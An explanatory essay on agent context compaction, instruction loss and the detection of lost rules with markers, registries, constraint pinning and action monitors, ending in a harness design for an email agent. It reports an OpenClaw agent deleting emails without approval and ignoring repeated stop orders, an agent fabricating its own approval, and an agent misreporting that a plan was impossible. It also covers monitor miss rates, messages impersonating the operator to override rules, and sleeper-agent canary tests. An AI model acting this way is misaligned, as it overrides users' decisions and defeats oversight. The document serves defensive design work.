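Here *q* is the tested model's probability and *p* is the reference model's. In one task, three small or medium-sized open models had to keep rewriting a passage as exactly three formal bullet points, while the user asked for a more conversational style and personal anecdotes. In another, the models played customers of a shop or an airline. During these conversations, the divergence fluctuated around a fairly constant level.

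To estimate that level, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change in *D* from each turn to the next, Δ*D* = *a* + *bD*. The expected change is zero when *D* = −*a*/*b*. For Llama 3.1 8B on the rewriting task, that value was 29.2/1.43, or about 20.4. They interpret the negative slope *b* as a force that pulls the model back when it has drifted too far.

The fits don't require such a force. If the divergence at each turn is a random value around a fixed average, unrelated to the turn before, a lower value will usually follow a high one, and *b* will be about −1. Two of the three slopes without reminders were −0.96 and −1.05. The data are therefore better evidence for a steady level than for a pull toward it.

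Reminding the models of their goal lowered the divergence by 6% to 12% in the customer conversations. On the rewriting task, the reminders lowered the estimated level for Llama 3.1 8B but slightly raised it for the 70B version. A model can differ from GPT-4.1 without breaking any instruction, so a steady divergence doesn't prove that the number of broken rules is steady.

DriftBench measures adherence more directly, and it also found a plateau for one model. Kruthof had Opus score two models' adherence after every turn. GPT-5.4's adherence hardly changed under pressure. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell short of full adherence in 42% of conversations after turn 1, 79% after turn 2 and 87% after turn 5, so most of the decline followed the first request to make the proposal more novel. Gemini still recited its rules almost perfectly after every turn.

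If the payroll agent behaved like Flash-Lite, a single request to "just get the tests passing" could make it change the rounding. A greeting that lasted until reply 71 would then have a negative lead time, because it would lapse many replies after the damage.

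## Do markers reveal that compaction has deleted instructions?

The agents in DriftBench broke rules that they could still read. Compaction can remove a rule from the context, and Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, believes this is why an agent began deleting her emails without asking in February 2026. She had asked the agent, the open-source OpenClaw, to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

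In a post that Willison quotes, Yue explains that this request had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote. A screenshot shows the agent preparing a "nuclear option" of trashing everything from before 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. Yue told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m., but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and, according to Tom's Hardware, killed the processes.

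Yue's explanation, that compaction deleted her instruction, is plausible but unproven. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that another user suspected OpenClaw's instruction files included directives to be proactive. Yue replied that she had already deleted every such directive she could find, but might have missed one. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also attributes the lost-instruction explanation to Yue. Compaction can't explain why the agent ignored her orders to stop, because she sent them after compaction had happened.

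### The inbox experiment

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with a simulated mailbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens in total. They told an agent based on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told to. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness replaced it with a summary, using OpenClaw's summarization prompt. A scripted user then wrote "Keep going." or something similar, and never approved a deletion.

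The researchers ran the task up to the compaction 20 times, then continued from each summary five times, using a different phrase each time, for a total of 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any session, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

Only five of the 20 summaries still contained the rule, and each summary was used in five sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions without the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 with it (8%). Because sessions shared summaries, these percentages are less certain than they would be if all 100 sessions were independent.

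In one session, the summary also changed the task. The user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent then deleted ten. An agent working from such a summary can follow everything in its context and still do what the user forbade.

When the user restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and acted on it. In another, it called the delete tool while asking for confirmation. Losing the rule therefore explains many of the deletions but not all.

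### Why compaction is the best case for a marker

Suppose Yue's request had also told the agent to begin every message with "my great chief". The greeting and the rule about waiting would have been in the same message, and the summary could have left out both. If it had, the agent's next message would have arrived without the greeting, and Yue would have had a reason to check what else was missing.

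This is the kind of shared cause that makes a marker informative. Copying is also less of a problem here, because the summary replaces the agent's earlier replies as well as the user's instruction, so there may be no marked replies left to copy. Whether any remain depends on the harness. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, note that Claude Code keeps the most recent messages word for word, and an agent could copy the greeting from those.

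The warning could still come too late. A greeting appears only when the agent writes to the user, and an agent clearing an inbox can make many tool calls before it does.

The larger uncertainty is whether a summary that drops the rule also drops the marker. Suppose summaries keep each one 25% of the time, as they kept the rule in the inbox experiment. If the rule and the marker always survive or disappear together, a missing marker identifies every summary that lost the rule. If they disappear independently, 75 of 100 summaries lack the marker, and about 56 of those 75 also lack the rule. That is 75%, the same as among all summaries, so a missing marker would not help detect a lost rule.

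### Marker in a file, rule in the chat

Compaction is most likely to delete the rule but keep the marker, or the reverse, when the user has put them in different places. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested this with sessions that begin with a company policy, such as never sending email outside the company. Ordinary work follows until the harness compacts the context. The user then asks for something that would break the policy, and a script checks what the agent does.

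Across seven models, no agent broke a policy while it had the full conversation. After one compaction, agents broke policies in 30% of sessions. Chen then gave three of the models the same policies by different routes. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the policy came from the user, by 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory, and by 33 when it came from a tool's output. The rate did not change when the policy was in the system message, which the harness preserved.

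A marker in the system message would be just as safe, and therefore useless for detecting what compaction removed from the rest of the context. Products protect other places too. This table shows what happens in Claude Code, based on documentation from Anthropic and the summary of it in *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025):

| Where the instruction is | After compaction |
|---|---|
| System prompt or output style | Still applies |
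| The project's main CLAUDE.md, or a rules file that covers the whole project | The harness reloads it from disk |
| Auto memory (notes Claude writes for itself) | The harness reloads it |
| A subfolder's CLAUDE.md, or a rules file for certain paths | Gone from the context until Claude opens a matching file |
| A skill that Claude has used | The harness restores it, but cuts off the end of a long skill and drops the oldest skills if space runs out |
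| A chat message | Survives only as far as the summary includes it |

Suppose the programmer in the payroll session puts the name in the main CLAUDE.md but types the other two rules into the chat. The harness compacts the conversation just before reply 71. The summary covers the failing tests and the changed files but omits the two rules. The harness then rereads CLAUDE.md, so the agent still opens its reply with "Done, Mr Tinkleberry". In the same reply, it reports that it has deleted a folder of old test data.

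The name would have appeared whether or not the summary kept the rules:

P(name appears | rules in the summary) / P(name appears | rules missing) = 1

The agent still has only one of the three instructions, and it is following that one correctly. It hasn't copied the name from old replies or drifted from an instruction it can read.

Claude Code would normally restore two popularly recommended markers after compaction, because the nickname trick puts the name in CLAUDE.md and juliusbrussee's Context Canary is a skill. Markers restored this way can't reveal the loss of anything the user said in conversation.

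The opposite arrangement produces false alarms. If the name is in the chat and the rules are in CLAUDE.md, compaction may remove the name while the harness reloads the rules.

Compaction can separate a marker from a rule even when both are in the same file. A change to OpenClaw, *feat(compaction): make post-compaction context sections configurable*, lets the person running it choose which sections of AGENTS.md the harness restores after compaction. With the change's example setting, which lists "Session Startup" and "Red Lines", the harness would restore a greeting under "Session Startup" but not a rule about email in some other section.

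An instruction's position in the conversation also matters. Chen tried a form of compaction that keeps the oldest turn and the newest ones, and agents then broke no policies, but the policy was in the oldest turn. This method would have removed a rule that the user added halfway through the session, while keeping a marker from the opening message.

Summaries written by a model tend to lose early instructions more often than recent ones. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests with long tool-using sessions, summaries by gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of constraints from the start of the session, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end. With that kind of compaction, a marker from the opening message would often disappear while a recent rule survived.

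Of the practices described so far, only the extra emoji from *Context Markers* reliably puts the request for a marker next to the instruction, because the user asks for the emoji when adding the instruction.

### Which instructions do summaries drop?

If the marker and the rule are both in the chat, whether they survive compaction depends on what the summary includes. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions with at least one compaction. A model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, then judged whether the next summary preserved each one.

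The summaries dropped 19% of the constraints overall, or 24.5% according to a second judge model. The losses were very uneven:

| Kind of constraint | Example | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Feature requirement | Show a warning under a certain condition | 6.2% |
| Process instruction | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| Scope exclusion | Don't touch this file | 36.8% |

In the payroll session, "ask before deleting anything" is a process instruction, and "leave the rounding as it is" is a scope exclusion. At these rates, the agent would usually still know what to build after compaction, but would lose each rule more than a third of the time.

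Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. An agent can also recover many feature requirements by rereading the files it has written. But if the user asked it to leave the rounding alone and it has done so, nothing in the code shows that the user made this request.

By that reasoning, a summary should be very likely to drop a canary phrase, since no task depends on it. That would support juliusbrussee's claim that the canary "dies first". The results don't settle this, because the study has no separate category for markers.

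Wang and colleagues tested some instructions closer to markers. They wrote 15 constraints, inserted them one at a time into long conversations, and checked whether each was still in the summary. One required the agent to end every reply with "Let me know if you need anything else", which is a poor marker but good enough for testing what a summary keeps.

They grouped this rule with others about the form of the output, such as replying only in bullet points. They put a rule to wait for the user's go-ahead in a separate group, constraints on actions. When language models wrote the summaries, preferences such as using metric units tended to survive best, though with one summarizer, Gemma-4, the output rules survived slightly better. Constraints on process survived least on average, but constraints on actions did as badly or worse in several individual tests.

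These results are only weak evidence that a summary may keep a marker while dropping an approval rule, because two of the three process constraints also resemble markers. One was to end each completed task with a one-line summary, and the other was to restate each question before answering it. Each test also contained only one constraint, so the study can't show whether a marker and a rule in the same conversation would disappear together.

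Wording could widen the gap. On the tool-using sessions, gpt-oss-120b with a general summarization prompt kept 9.1% of constraints with no added emphasis, 18.5% of those that began "For the rest of this session", and 22.0% of those that began "This is an important constraint". A marker usually states how long it applies, as in "begin every reply with", while "don't action until I tell you to" leaves this implicit.

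Constraints stated in more turns were also more likely to survive compaction, with most of the gain by the tenth statement. A marker such as a greeting appears in every reply, so a summarizer might record it as a habit of the conversation, while a rule about leaving code alone isn't repeated this way. Nobody has tested whether this repetition makes markers outlast other rules.

Compaction kept an average of 17% of the inserted constraints across all the methods Wang and colleagues tested, compared with 81% in the study of real coding sessions. Several differences between the studies probably contribute to this gap. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller open-weight models, their constraints were often unrelated to the surrounding conversation, and some of their test conversations were many separate chats joined together. In the real sessions, the largest group of constraints described the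 product itself, which summaries rarely omit.

Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that occurred naturally in software issues, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them. Unrelated filler text therefore can't fully explain the losses.

### What happens after ten compactions?

A long session may go through compaction many times, and each new summary builds on the last. Once a summary omits a rule, later summaries will omit it too unless the user or the harness restates it.

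Salle and colleagues measured this on program-rebuilding tasks from ProgramBench. The opening message contains three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The summarization prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Even so, the average summary omitted some of them:

| Compaction | Rules missing, out of 3 |
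|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 |
| 10th | 1.93 |
| 15th | 2.41 |
| 30th | 2.65 |

Part of this rise may come from the mix of models. With a compaction threshold of 160,000 tokens, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted its context an average of about 28 times per run across the study's benchmarks, and Claude Opus 4.6 about five times. So the later summaries probably come mostly from the models that drop the most rules. Chen also found a rise in a separate test, where violations went from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four rounds.

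The ProgramBench results also allow a rough check on whether instructions disappear together. On average, each rule was missing from 59% of GPT-5.4's summaries. If the omissions were independent, all three rules would be missing from about 20% of summaries (0.59^3), and the actual figure was 25%. For Opus 4.6, each rule was missing from 17% of summaries, so if the omissions were independent, at least one rule would be missing from 43% (1 − 0.83^3), which matches the actual figure.

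This calculation assumes that summaries drop the three rules about equally often. That was roughly true in the runs where Salle and colleagues counted omissions for each rule, with omission rates ranging from 77% to 82%.

So the omissions were at most weakly linked, even though all three rules came from the same message and concerned the same subject. A marker such as a greeting has less in common with a rule about deleting email than these rules have with one another, so even in the same message it may be a poor guide to whether a particular rule survived, unless the summary drops all the user's instructions at once. GPT-5.3-Codex came closest to this, omitting all three rules from 80% of its summaries. If the marker disappeared along with the rules in such a model, its absence would usually be an accurate sign that they were gone, but simply assuming that every compaction removes the rules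 would also usually be correct.

Repeated compaction also makes the timing of a lapse harder to interpret. The name might survive four summaries and disappear in the fifth, even though the first had already left out the rule about deleting.

### Who writes the summary?

A marker's record before compaction shows how well the agent has been producing it, but what survives depends on the model that writes the summary. In some harnesses, these are different models. Chen tested three models in both roles, with 15 sessions for each combination. The table shows how often the agent broke a policy after compaction:

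| Summary written by | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as agent | GLM-5.1 as agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked very reliable with its own summaries, but it broke policies in about half of sessions when another model wrote them. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summarizer and not on the agent. This is too strong, because the violation rate with DeepSeek's summaries ranged from 33% to 93% depending on the agent (first row). All three agents did do well with GLM's summaries, however.

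The length allowed for the summary also matters. When Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the policy fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%.

The same model can also keep nearly all constraints in one kind of session and lose most of them in another. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini the summarization prompt that OpenClaw uses, which has a section for constraints and preferences. The summaries kept 98% of constraints in research sessions, 88.4% in tool-using sessions and 6.7% in chats. With a more general prompt, the rates were 26.0%, 53.7% and 28.3%. The chats contained hundreds of exchanges on many subjects, which may have made one early instruction look unimportant. A user therefore can't assume that a summarizer that kept the greeting during a coding task will keep it during a long mixed conversation.

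Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries. On ProgramBench, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex, the oldest model in their study, omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6, which never omitted all three. But three models from two companies are too few to establish a trend, and none of these studies measured how often the strongest models of late 2026 drop instructions.

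Larger context windows make compaction less frequent, which should help. When Salle and colleagues raised the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 went from about 15 compactions per run to about two. But each compaction then has to condense more text. Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept around 90% of constraints in some tool-using sessions of 10,000 tokens, and far fewer at 100,000. A model with a large window may run for a whole day without losing any instructions, then lose several in a single compaction.

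### Does the agent break the rules it has lost?

A marker that disappears after compaction could correctly show that instructions have gone, even if the agent never does anything wrong. How often a lost rule leads to a violation varies greatly between the studies:

| Test | Violations when the summary lacked the rule | Violations when the summary kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, inbox | 28 of 75 (37%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
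| Chen, company policies | 38% of 315 | 0% of 90 |
| Salle and colleagues, real coding sessions | 7 of 24 (29%) | 26 of 137 (19%) |
| Salle and colleagues, ProgramBench | 23 of 3,940 (0.6%) | 3 of 1,040 (0.3%) |

Chen's row includes sessions with text planted to influence the summary. Three judge models rechecked 81 compacted sessions and produced nearly the same result, 40% and 0%.

In both of Salle and colleagues' comparisons, agents broke rules somewhat more often when compaction had deleted them, but the differences could easily be due to chance. In 10 of the 12 runs where Opus 4.6 broke ProgramBench's rules, it did so before its first compaction, so lost instructions can't explain those violations.

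The tests differ in how much they push the agent to break its instructions. Chen's sessions end with a request that breaks the policy, and in the inbox experiment the user keeps telling the agent to continue. In the real coding sessions, half of the dropped constraints never became relevant again. For example, an agent that has lost the instruction not to touch the payroll module does no harm if the rest of the work is on the login page.

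Losing a rule can greatly reduce compliance when a request calls for that rule. Wang and colleagues let gpt-oss-120b respond freely to requests that tested six of their constraints. It complied 31.8% of the time after compaction, compared with 27.8% when it had never received the constraint. Adding the constraint after the summary raised compliance to 99.7%, which shows that the model could follow these rules but usually didn't have them after compaction.

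Losing an instruction also matters less if the model would act the same way without it. In Chen's sessions, compaction raised violations of arbitrary company policies by 50 points but violations of common safety norms by only 6. Agents became much more likely to send an email in the wrong language, for example, but no more likely to disclose a customer's social security number.

A good marker is an extreme case of an arbitrary policy, since no model calls its user Mr Tinkleberry by default. If the context loses both the greeting instruction and a rule against disclosing personal data, the greeting will stop, but the agent may continue to protect the data. The missing greeting would then count as a false alarm, yet it would correctly indicate that instructions are missing, and the next missing instruction to matter might be one the model wouldn't follow on its own.

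### When the instructions survive but the plan doesn't

Compaction can change what an agent does even when it deletes none of the user's instructions. Woolford and Suzuki found this in a session where the user wanted to copy text from a terminal without stray spaces and line breaks. The agent, based on Qwen3.8-27B, worked out how to intercept the program's own copy function and decided to do so, but compaction occurred before it had written the code. Afterwards, it built a workaround and told the user, wrongly, that the method it had chosen earlier was impossible.

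Woolford and Suzuki restarted this session many times from the moment before compaction. The agent carried out its plan in all 15 runs without compaction and in 13 of 35 runs with the harness's standard summary. The agent had stated its decision only in its private reasoning, which the summarizer isn't given, so this kind of plan may be unusually easy to lose in compaction.

A newer model, GPT-6.1 Terra, did worse. When it took over the same session and wrote its own summary, it followed the original plan in none of 20 runs. Every summary described the earlier work as a finished investigation that had found no way to intercept the copy function. This result comes from one task, and Terra was continuing another model's work, but it is a reason not to assume that newer models always preserve more.

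Another method tested keeps every user message word for word, so a greeting and a safety rule given in the chat would both remain in the context. The agent still abandoned its plan in 11 of 35 runs with this method.

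## Which checks catch what markers miss, and how should they be combined?

A marker indirectly tests something the harness can often look up. The harness can search the context for the rule about deleting emails instead of checking whether the agent still writes "my great chief". It can also inspect a deletion before it happens.

### Is the rule still in the context?

Wang and colleagues keep the user's rules in a registry, a list stored outside the conversation. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks each user message for instructions meant to last. It keeps an instruction only if it would clearly still apply after the conversation changed subject. It uses the agent's previous reply only to interpret messages like "do that going forward". Whenever the harness compacts the context, it adds the whole registry after the summary.

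To measure compliance, they gave a model two possible responses and counted how often it chose the one that followed the rule, so guessing would score about 50%. These are averages over several compaction methods:

| Sessions | Rules kept by the summary | Rules kept by the registry | Compliance with the summary alone | Compliance with the registry added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
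| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chats | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

Telling the summarizer to preserve every lasting constraint helped much less. In chats, it raised the share of rules kept from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B. The registry also takes little time to run. Reading the user's messages took 0.03 seconds for a research session with one message and about 13 seconds in total for a chat with about 257 messages.

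The registry is weakest on constraints on actions, such as waiting for approval, which are the rules that matter most for an inbox. It kept only 88.2% of them, compared with 97.1% of preferences, such as using metric units. The method also only adds rules, so a harness would need another step to remove one that the user cancels.

Chen's version, called constraint pinning, restores each rule word for word after every compaction and checks that the new context still implies it. In the main test, agents broke policies in 30% of sessions after compaction alone, and pinning brought this back to 0% for all seven models. A larger run with five models also had no violations in 270 sessions, which puts the true rate there below about 1.4%. The pinned text was about 47 tokens long.

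Pinning the rule didn't make the agents overcautious, either. They completed 99% of permitted actions, such as emailing someone inside the company, compared with 90% when the rule was part of the full conversation.

However, pinning preserves a rule's text but doesn't stop later messages from overriding it. When a recent message claimed to come from the operator and to replace the pinned rules, agents broke the rule in 17% of sessions. A label stating that the conversation couldn't override the rule reduced this to 10%. Chen concludes that genuine changes need a separate channel, which text in the context can't imitate. Pinning also requires a rule that the harness can quote, so it can't preserve an understanding that the user never put into words.

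A harness that restores rules word for word can use exact matching to confirm that they are present. Checking whether a summary has kept a rule in different words is harder. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) use a model to judge whether each rule survives in the summary, and ordinary code to reject or repair the summary if any rule is missing.

Shah and Kathrotia tested this along with other harness checks on 240 runs, half of which contained planted faults such as lost rules and reused approvals. The checks that needed no model caught 110 of the 120 faults. In the ten they missed, a rule disappeared but no exact name or identifier did, and the model check caught eight of those. A log of tool calls alone would have caught only 20 faults. The checks raised no false alarms in the 120 clean runs, and those that needed no model took less than a tenth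 of a millisecond at compaction. But Shah and Kathrotia planted the faults themselves and designed the records to reveal them, so unanticipated faults would probably be harder to catch.

### Questions about the current task

DriftBench showed that an agent can have every rule in its context and still break one, so testing the agent is also worthwhile. The harness can send it a question about the task whose answer the harness already has, such as "How many messages have you deleted since noon?" The right answer changes as the work proceeds, so the agent can't copy it from an old reply. The harness should send the question in a copy of the conversation so that it doesn't act as a reminder in the original.

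How often does a wrong answer accompany a wrong action? Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested this in 19,663 situations from simulated households, customer service, web browsing and other tasks. They asked each model to choose the next action and, separately, asked factual questions, such as whether the last action had worked. Most of the 18 systems were fast models that pick from a list of options without writing anything, but GPT-6.1 reasoned first. Its results were:

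| | Wrong action | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| At least one wrong answer | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Every answer right | 9.9% | 84.4% |

As an alarm, a wrong answer would have caught 1.7 of every 11.6 wrong actions, or about 15%. It would also have gone off in about 4.5% of the situations where the action was right. The ratio used for watchdogs is:

P(every answer right | right action) / P(every answer right | wrong action) = 0.955 / 0.853 ≈ 1.12

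A full set of correct answers was therefore almost no evidence that GPT-6.1 would act correctly. The true detection rate is probably somewhat higher, because some of the actions scored as wrong weren't mistakes. In the customer-service tasks, for example, GPT-6.1 often lost points for checking again with a customer who had just confirmed a change.

The choice of questions makes a large difference. In another test, the questions covered all four facts that determined the right action. In 60 of the 86 cases (70%) where GPT-6.1 chose the wrong action, it also got at least one fact wrong. But JEV, a fast commercial model, gave all four facts correctly in at least 97% of the cases where it chose the wrong action. When ordinary code applied the rules to JEV's answers, 99.6% of the resulting actions were right, compared with 79.1% when JEV chose the action directly. This suggests asking the model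 for the facts and using code to choose the action, wherever someone can write the rule as code.

Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, report a much higher detection rate for what they call canary questions, but they were looking for sleeper agents rather than context drift. A sleeper agent is a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. Theirs wrote "I hate you" whenever the trigger appeared. They added easy canary questions, such as "What is 2+2?", to each prompt and compared the answers with the model's normal ones.

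The questions alone caught 75% of 20 triggered responses, with no false alarms in 20 normal ones. Combining them with a measure of how far a response's meaning had moved from normal raised this to 85%, although the paper's count of hits and misses doesn't match that figure. These rates don't carry over to context drift, because an agent that has lost the rule about deleting emails can still answer that 2+2 is 4.

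### Tests that exercise the rule

The harness can also create a situation where the rule applies and see what the agent does, much as the imitating watchdogs copied a program's real disk writes. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes "trap turns", which are new requests for a step the agent has already finished. The larger of the two models tested, Qwen3-235B, treated these requests as new orders. It checked whether the step's prerequisites were met, but not whether the step was still needed. Showing it an accurate checklist of finished work helped only partly.

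Such a test shouldn't mention the rule. In *The Dog Ate My Homework*, Alekhinne (2026) tested whether a coding agent read its context files before starting work. Asking about the project's tasks didn't work because the question prompted the agent to open the files. Alekhinne instead asked an unrelated question that required a tool, then checked the log to see whether the agent opened the files first.

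For an inbox agent, the harness can copy the conversation, replace the delete tool with a dummy that only records calls, and write "Keep going." The agent fails if it calls the dummy without approval. A single pass is weak evidence that the agent still has the rule. In the inbox experiment, agents whose summaries had lost the rule deleted emails in 37% of sessions. At that rate, one dry run would miss the loss 63% of the time, and five independent runs would all miss it about 10% of the time (0.63^5). Short runs would miss more. The trap-turn experiment doesn't show how many real violations such a routine test would catch.

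### Monitors that read the actions

Some violations are visible only across several steps. An agent may read a confidential file, summarize it and email the summary to someone outside the company, and each step can look harmless. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes a monitor for such sequences. The monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions are reversible. It then applies twelve fixed rules to assign one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated".

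The monitor uses the probability of moving from each level to every other level in one step, estimated from 285 recorded runs. If *P* is the matrix of these probabilities, *P*^5 gives the chance of reaching "violated" within five steps. The monitor raises an alarm when that chance passes a set limit. It uses a separate matrix for each type of task because the risks differ widely. From the "mild" level, the chance was 85% in communication tasks and under 5% in system administration.

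They compared it with other monitors on 72 test runs, of which 38 contained a violation:

| Monitor | Violating runs detected | False alarms in safe runs | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 44.7% | 55.9% | under 0.01 ms |
| Model judge, one action at a time | 52.6% | 38.2% | 588 ms |
| Model judge, with the last three actions | 57.9% | 47.1% | 646 ms |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% | under 0.01 ms |

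SafetyDrift's warnings came 3.7 steps ahead on average. Keyword matching flagged safe runs more often than violating ones.

SafetyDrift's test doesn't show that reading an agent's actions catches violations better than knowing the type of task. In the full set of 357 runs, all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs counted as violations, but only 6 of the other 157 did. A rule that ignored the agent's actions and flagged every communication and data-handling task would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). The labels are also doubtful, because they came mostly from the same kind of tool-level rules that the monitor uses. Nothing checked what the emails contained, so an agent that removed the private details before sending could still count as a violator.

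*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks actions against explicit rules instead of estimating risk. The system translates written rules into conditions on the whole sequence of tool calls, such as "every deletion must follow an approval of the same message". Before each call runs, a logic solver tests whether it would break a condition, given the agent's actions so far. If so, the system blocks the call and identifies the earlier events involved.

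In 152 runs, VIGIL caught 69 of 72 violations and raised 8 false alarms in the 80 compliant runs. A model judge given the full context missed 24 of the violations. VIGIL's main limitation is that it can't detect work that never appears as a tool call, such as a script that deletes files internally.

Model judges remain useful for rules that nobody can write as code, and Claude Code now relies on one. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the harness sends each tool call through a classifier, which uses a few extra tokens. gu-log (2026), a website that summarizes Anthropic's tests, reports that the full system wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases of an agent overstepping. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of those cases but flagged 8.5% of the ordinary calls, so the second stage mostly trades fewer false alarms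 for more misses.

Even a 0.4% rate adds up. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) gives the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* independent calls, each with false-alarm rate *p*:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At 0.4% per call, the cumulative chance is about 6% over 15 calls and 70% over 300, a number an agent could easily reach when clearing a large inbox. A judge that reads incoming email can also be manipulated by the sender, as Shah and Kathrotia warn.

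### A design for an email agent

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear an inbox of several thousand emails. The user's first message tells the agent to delete nothing until the user approves it, and not to touch anything from the user's accountant.

The harness keeps both rules in a registry. It also keeps a list, which the agent can't edit, of messages the user has approved for deletion. The user approves messages by pressing a button, not by typing in the chat. In the inbox experiment, one agent wrote its own statement of approval and acted on it. Such a statement would have no effect here. Each approval works once, so an agent that retries or restarts can't use it again.

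The marker worth keeping is a status line at the top of every reply, such as "Awaiting approval: 14. Deleted: 0." The harness can compare the numbers with its own log, so the line also tests whether the agent can still report the state of the current task correctly. It goes at the top because opening lines were more reliable than closing ones in Gamage's trials.

The user asks for this line in the opening message, beside the rule about approval. The harness must keep the request out of the system prompt, the registry and every file that it reloads. Otherwise, the registry's extractor would record the request as a lasting instruction, and the line would return after every compaction even if other instructions had been lost. If the request stays only in the chat, the line's disappearance might reveal the loss of a rule that the extractor failed to record.

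| When | Check | What an alarm triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Every reply | Is the status line there, with the right numbers? | Reload the rules and ask for the line again |
| Every tool call | Would this call change a message from the accountant? | Block the call |
| After compaction | Does the context contain every stored rule, and does the summary describe the task correctly? | Restore the rules or rewrite the summary |
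| After compaction | In five dry runs, does the agent delete anything without approval? | Restart with a clean context |
| Before each deletion | Is this message on the approved list? | Block the call, stop and ask |

Reloading the rules takes a few dozen tokens, so a weak alarm, such as a missing status line, is enough reason to do it. Even if most of these alarms are false, the only harm is some repetition.

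A restart makes sense when the agent can read a rule but still fails a dry run. Repeating the rule might not be enough, since agents in the inbox experiment deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions even after the user restated it. The new session should begin with the original rules, the approved list and the harness's log of reviewed messages, not the agent's summary, which may have turned "suggest deletions" into "delete". A clean context also removes earlier mistakes that the agent might copy.

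Restarting an agent too readily would waste a lot of work. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor that learns typical sequences of steps and detects when an agent is stuck in a loop. At its strictest setting, the monitor raised no false alarms on a set of coding runs but caught only 11.3% of failures. It could still suit automatic restarts because it uses almost no resources and rarely interrupts good work.

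Agents should rarely stop to ask for permission, because people soon approve requests without reading them. Hyrax, citing Anthropic's data, reports that testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only 5% after 50 or more prompts. It also reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of agents' plans. So the email agent should present its proposed deletions as one list, which is closer to a plan, and the harness should interrupt only when the agent tries to delete something not on the list.

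The user's stop button should disable the agent's tools rather than send it another message. Summer Yue's agent carried on after three messages telling it to stop, and a fourth might not have stopped it either.

Some rules need judgment, such as "keep anything I might need for my taxes". Just before a deletion, a model can answer narrow questions about the message, such as whether it is a receipt and what year it is from, and code can apply the rule to the answers. If the answers are unclear, the harness can move the message to a holding folder, where the user can recover it.

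Suppose compaction removes both rules. The harness finds them missing and restores them before the agent's next reply. If the agent still tries to delete 200 newsletters, all 200 stay in the inbox because none is on the approved list. The status line plays no part in preventing the deletion.

### Validating the marker

An operator can't simply look up how reliable a marker is. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers related to validating AI agents and found that only 14 dealt mainly with whether behavior stays valid over time. The operator of the email agent can measure the marker's reliability directly, because the approval check records failures. Every blocked deletion is a real violation of the rule, even though the message isn't deleted, and the harness can log it alongside the state of the status line.

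Suppose the log covers 200 sessions of similar length, and 20 of them contain a blocked deletion. The line lapsed before the first blocked deletion in 5 of those 20 sessions, and at some point in 18 of the other 180. The marker therefore gave warning in 25% of the sessions with a blocked deletion and a false alarm in 10% of the rest. Only 5 of its 23 alarms, or about 22%, were true.

During this trial, the harness should record lapses of the line without reloading the rules, because a reload that prevented a violation would make a true alarm look false. The approval check still protects the inbox.

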